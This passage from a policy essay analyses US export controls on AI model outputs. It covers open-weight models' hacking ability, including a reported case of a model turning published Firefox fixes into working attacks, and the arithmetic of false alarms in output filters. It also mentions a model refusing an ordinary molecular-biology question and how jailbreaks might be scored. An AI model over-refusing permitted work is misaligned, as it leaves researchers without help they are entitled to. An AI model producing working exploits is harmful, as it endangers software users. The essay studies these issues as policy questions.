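Practical skill is much less of an obstacle in hacking, because a model can write the tool itself. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, studied the time between when a security fix is published and when the update reaches users' computers. GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. This is stronger evidence of real danger than a quiz score, because people use Firefox. It does not establish whether any of the attack code was controlled technology, and the model started from public fixes.

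It also shows the main weakness of controlling American models, which is that foreigners can get similar help elsewhere. Anyone can download GLM-5.3 and run it without a provider's filters. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had few safeguards of its own. It refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

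Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long they took to match scores that closed models had already achieved. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's October analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports a gap of that length for GLM-5.3. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

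AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so even if the June 2026 order had stayed in force, it would have kept that level of hacking ability from foreigners for only about five months.

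Five months is long enough to find and repair many software flaws, if the people who maintain the software have the better model during that time. Uren (2026) therefore went too far in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* by arguing, as early as June, that limiting access to such models had become pointless. A five-month delay is worth much less for a turbine blade, because an engine maker can use a good casting method for decades.

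These measurements cover general ability and hacking, so they do not show that a Chinese model can supply the blade method. A model that writes excellent attack code may give poor instructions for casting metal. The Law Reform Institute's test of controlled military information, described earlier, covered only American models. The Chinese models also depend partly on the American ones. If distillation explains part of their progress, restricting bulk access to American models' answers might slow the next generation of Chinese models.

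The EAR allow BIS to remove or loosen a control when a comparable item is available abroad. Just Security points out that BIS makes this judgment item by item, which is hard to do for a model whose answers can fall under hundreds of control-list entries. BIS would have to test the leading foreign models subject by subject and repeat the tests every few months.

### What controls would cost

Filters that block too much already annoy scientists. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) tested several models on a question about preparing clinical samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. A molecular biologist who wrote the question and helped run the test graded the reports by Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro at 85 percent and the one by Claude Opus 5 at 75 percent. DeepSeek's report cost five cents. The test had only one question and one grader, and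 the refusal came from a company's safety filter, not an export rule. But it shows that researchers are likely to turn to Chinese models if American ones refuse ordinary technical questions.

Allied governments have a similar choice. Woodward and Rogoyski report that after the June order the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. They compare this to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis, so Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Few countries could afford to build their own frontier models. Many would turn to Chinese weights instead, giving the United States less influence over what those models refuse to do.

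### How export rules hinder safety testing

Export rules can make it harder to find out whether a model is dangerous, because showing a foreign specialist what a model wrote about a pathogen can count as an export. Bloomfield and colleagues write that getting a license can take a month or more, while competition pushes AI companies to finish their tests in weeks. A company can delay the release, risk a violation, or accept a worse test by using only American testers.

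The difficulty is greater under the ITAR. The EAR's lenient treatment of allies extends to the 43 members of the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons. The ITAR have exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, but these do not cover controlled information about biological agents. American testers might also fear that getting a model to describe biological-weapons work breaks the EAR's rule against supporting such work. Bloomfield and colleagues think this should not break the rule, since the tests are meant to prevent misuse, but BIS has not confirmed this.

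It is hard to say how much testing has suffered. OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing", but Bloomfield and colleagues name no test that a company dropped or postponed. They note that both agencies can issue authorizations lasting several years, so a company would not have to apply before each release. They also think the rules give developers a good reason to test their models thoroughly, since developers may be liable for the models' outputs to foreigners.

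### The developer's trilemma

Just Security's article describes three options for a developer whose model can produce controlled information, and finds all of them unacceptable. The developer could classify every answer before sending it, but it doesn't have time to do this and can't reliably tell who the user is. It could block whole fields, but the control lists cover so much of aerospace, manufacturing and computing that the model would be much less useful to engineers and students. Or it could release the model without controls and break the law whenever a controlled answer reaches someone who isn't allowed to receive it.

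In practice, developers filter what they can and accept that some controlled answers will get through. Under strict liability, a good filter reduces the number of violations, but developers are still liable for those that remain.

### A filter and a billion queries

Even an accurate filter could make many mistakes. Suppose a provider handles a billion queries a day and one in a million would produce a controlled answer that needs a license, or 1,000 a day. If the filter catches 99 percent of those and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of harmless answers, it would miss 10 controlled answers a day and block about a million harmless ones. All these rates are assumptions.

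The filter then stops 990 controlled answers and misses 10. It also blocks about a million harmless ones, because 0.1 percent of nearly a billion is a very large number. Only about one blocked answer in a thousand is really controlled. The result depends heavily on the assumed rates:

| Controlled answers | Harmless answers wrongly blocked | Caught per day | Missed per day | Harmless answers blocked per day | Share of blocked answers that are controlled |
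|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 990 | 10 | about 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 990 | 10 | about 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 99,000 | 1,000 | about 1,000,000 | 9% |

A filter that wrongly blocked one answer in a thousand would mainly affect people who ask technical questions, though it would be a minor nuisance for most users. If 1 percent of all queries concern controlled fields and nearly all the mistakes occur there, the filter would block about one in ten harmless questions in those fields.

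Human reviewers could not correct the filter's mistakes in time. If an expert needed two hours to classify each blocked answer, reviewing a million answers would take 250,000 people a full eight-hour day. A second automated check is more promising. If it continued to block only 1 percent of the harmless answers that the first filter had blocked, the number of harmless answers blocked would fall from a million to about 10,000. This works only if the second system does not repeat the first one's mistakes, and it would also release some controlled answers.

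At the EAR's civil maximum of $374,474 per violation, the ten missed answers would expose the provider to penalties of about $3.7 million a day, or nearly $1.4 billion a year. BIS would be unlikely to seek anything close to that from a company with a serious filter, but the company's lawyers have no rule to support that prediction.

Showing that a filter is this accurate would also take a large test. To be 95 percent confident that it wrongly blocks fewer than one harmless answer in a thousand, a tester would need to run about 3,000 harmless examples without a false alarm. Anthropic's published test of its nuclear classifier included only about 80 harmless examples.

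### Comparing the remedies

The main proposals differ in what they would stop and in who would bear the cost.

| Remedy | What it would catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Official guidance | Nothing directly, but providers would know what to look for | Officials' time, and possibly an answer that providers dislike |
| Short list of high-risk subjects | The most dangerous answers | Other controlled engineering gets through |
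| Safe harbor for good safeguards | Whatever the required safeguards catch | Some unlicensed exports go unpunished |
| Identity checks | Foreign users who sign up honestly | Privacy, and delay for legitimate users |
| Release to trusted partners | Most hostile users of one model | Everyone else waits, including allies |
| Temporary control-list entry | Exports of a named model or technology | License applications, and little effect on remote use |

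Official guidance is the easiest remedy and would help most with safety testing. Bloomfield and colleagues want BIS and the State Department to confirm that genuine biosecurity tests are in the national interest, explain which licenses to use, and promise quick decisions. For ordinary customers, guidance could clarify whether a provider should classify single answers or whole conversations, and whether the provider is the exporter, but it would not make filters more accurate.

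Filtering would be easier if it covered only a short list of subjects. Just Security recommends concentrating on the most sensitive technologies and being more flexible about other dual-use items. Anthropic's nuclear classifier already covers one of those sensitive technologies. A list limited to, say, nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missile guidance would miss the turbine-blade method, even though both control lists cover such methods. That seems acceptable, because a broader filter would block many harmless questions about metal.

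The list would need a safe harbor, because otherwise a provider would remain strictly liable for everything outside the list. Under the safe harbor, a provider that had tested its filters, kept records and promptly corrected known failures would face no penalties for the answers it missed. The hard part is deciding which failures are serious. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The jailbreak behind the June order would presumably have scored low on the first measure, since weaker models could reproduce the result. A government testing body would have to check the scores, because a company should not be the only judge of its own failures.

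Bloomfield and colleagues propose a separate safe harbor for safety testing. Approved organizations could share results with foreign specialists from low-risk countries without a license for each case, as long as the organizations screened their staff, kept records and accepted regular audits. The safe harbor would cover few people, all of whom the organizations would know by name, so the risk of leaks looks small compared with the benefit of better tests.

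Identity checks would address the other half of the classification problem, determining who is asking. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy after the June order to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. The provider would also need to know each user's location and residency status. Such data would help with honest users but would do much less against a foreign intelligence service, because distillers have already opened tens of thousands of false accounts and resellers offer access to anyone who pays. Checking everyone, including people who only want recipes, would not be worth the burden. Checking only the users who want fewer restrictions on a sensitive subject would be easier to justify, and would give legitimate researchers a way past the filter.

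Release to trusted partners restricts who can use a model rather than what it can answer, so it needs no filter. The Commerce Department's second letter in June took this approach for Mythos 5, and HSF Kramer cites reports that the government asked OpenAI to begin releasing GPT-5.6 the same way. The approach suits models with hacking ability because partners can repair their software before a similar open-weight model appears. Evidence on how far open-weight models lag suggests a head start of roughly four to seven months. However, a small hospital or a power company in an allied country may be left out even though it needs the model as much as a large American bank does, and the officials who choose the partners also decide who gets a commercial advantage.

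A temporary entry in the 0Y521 series, which Mayer Brown suggested, would at least apply to every developer. But an entry for a class of models would not make remote use an export. BIS could instead limit the entry to a narrow kind of technology, such as unpublished methods for a particular weapon component. The entry would then cover that technology whether it appeared in a model's answer or an engineer's email, and providers would have a specific description to use in building a filter.
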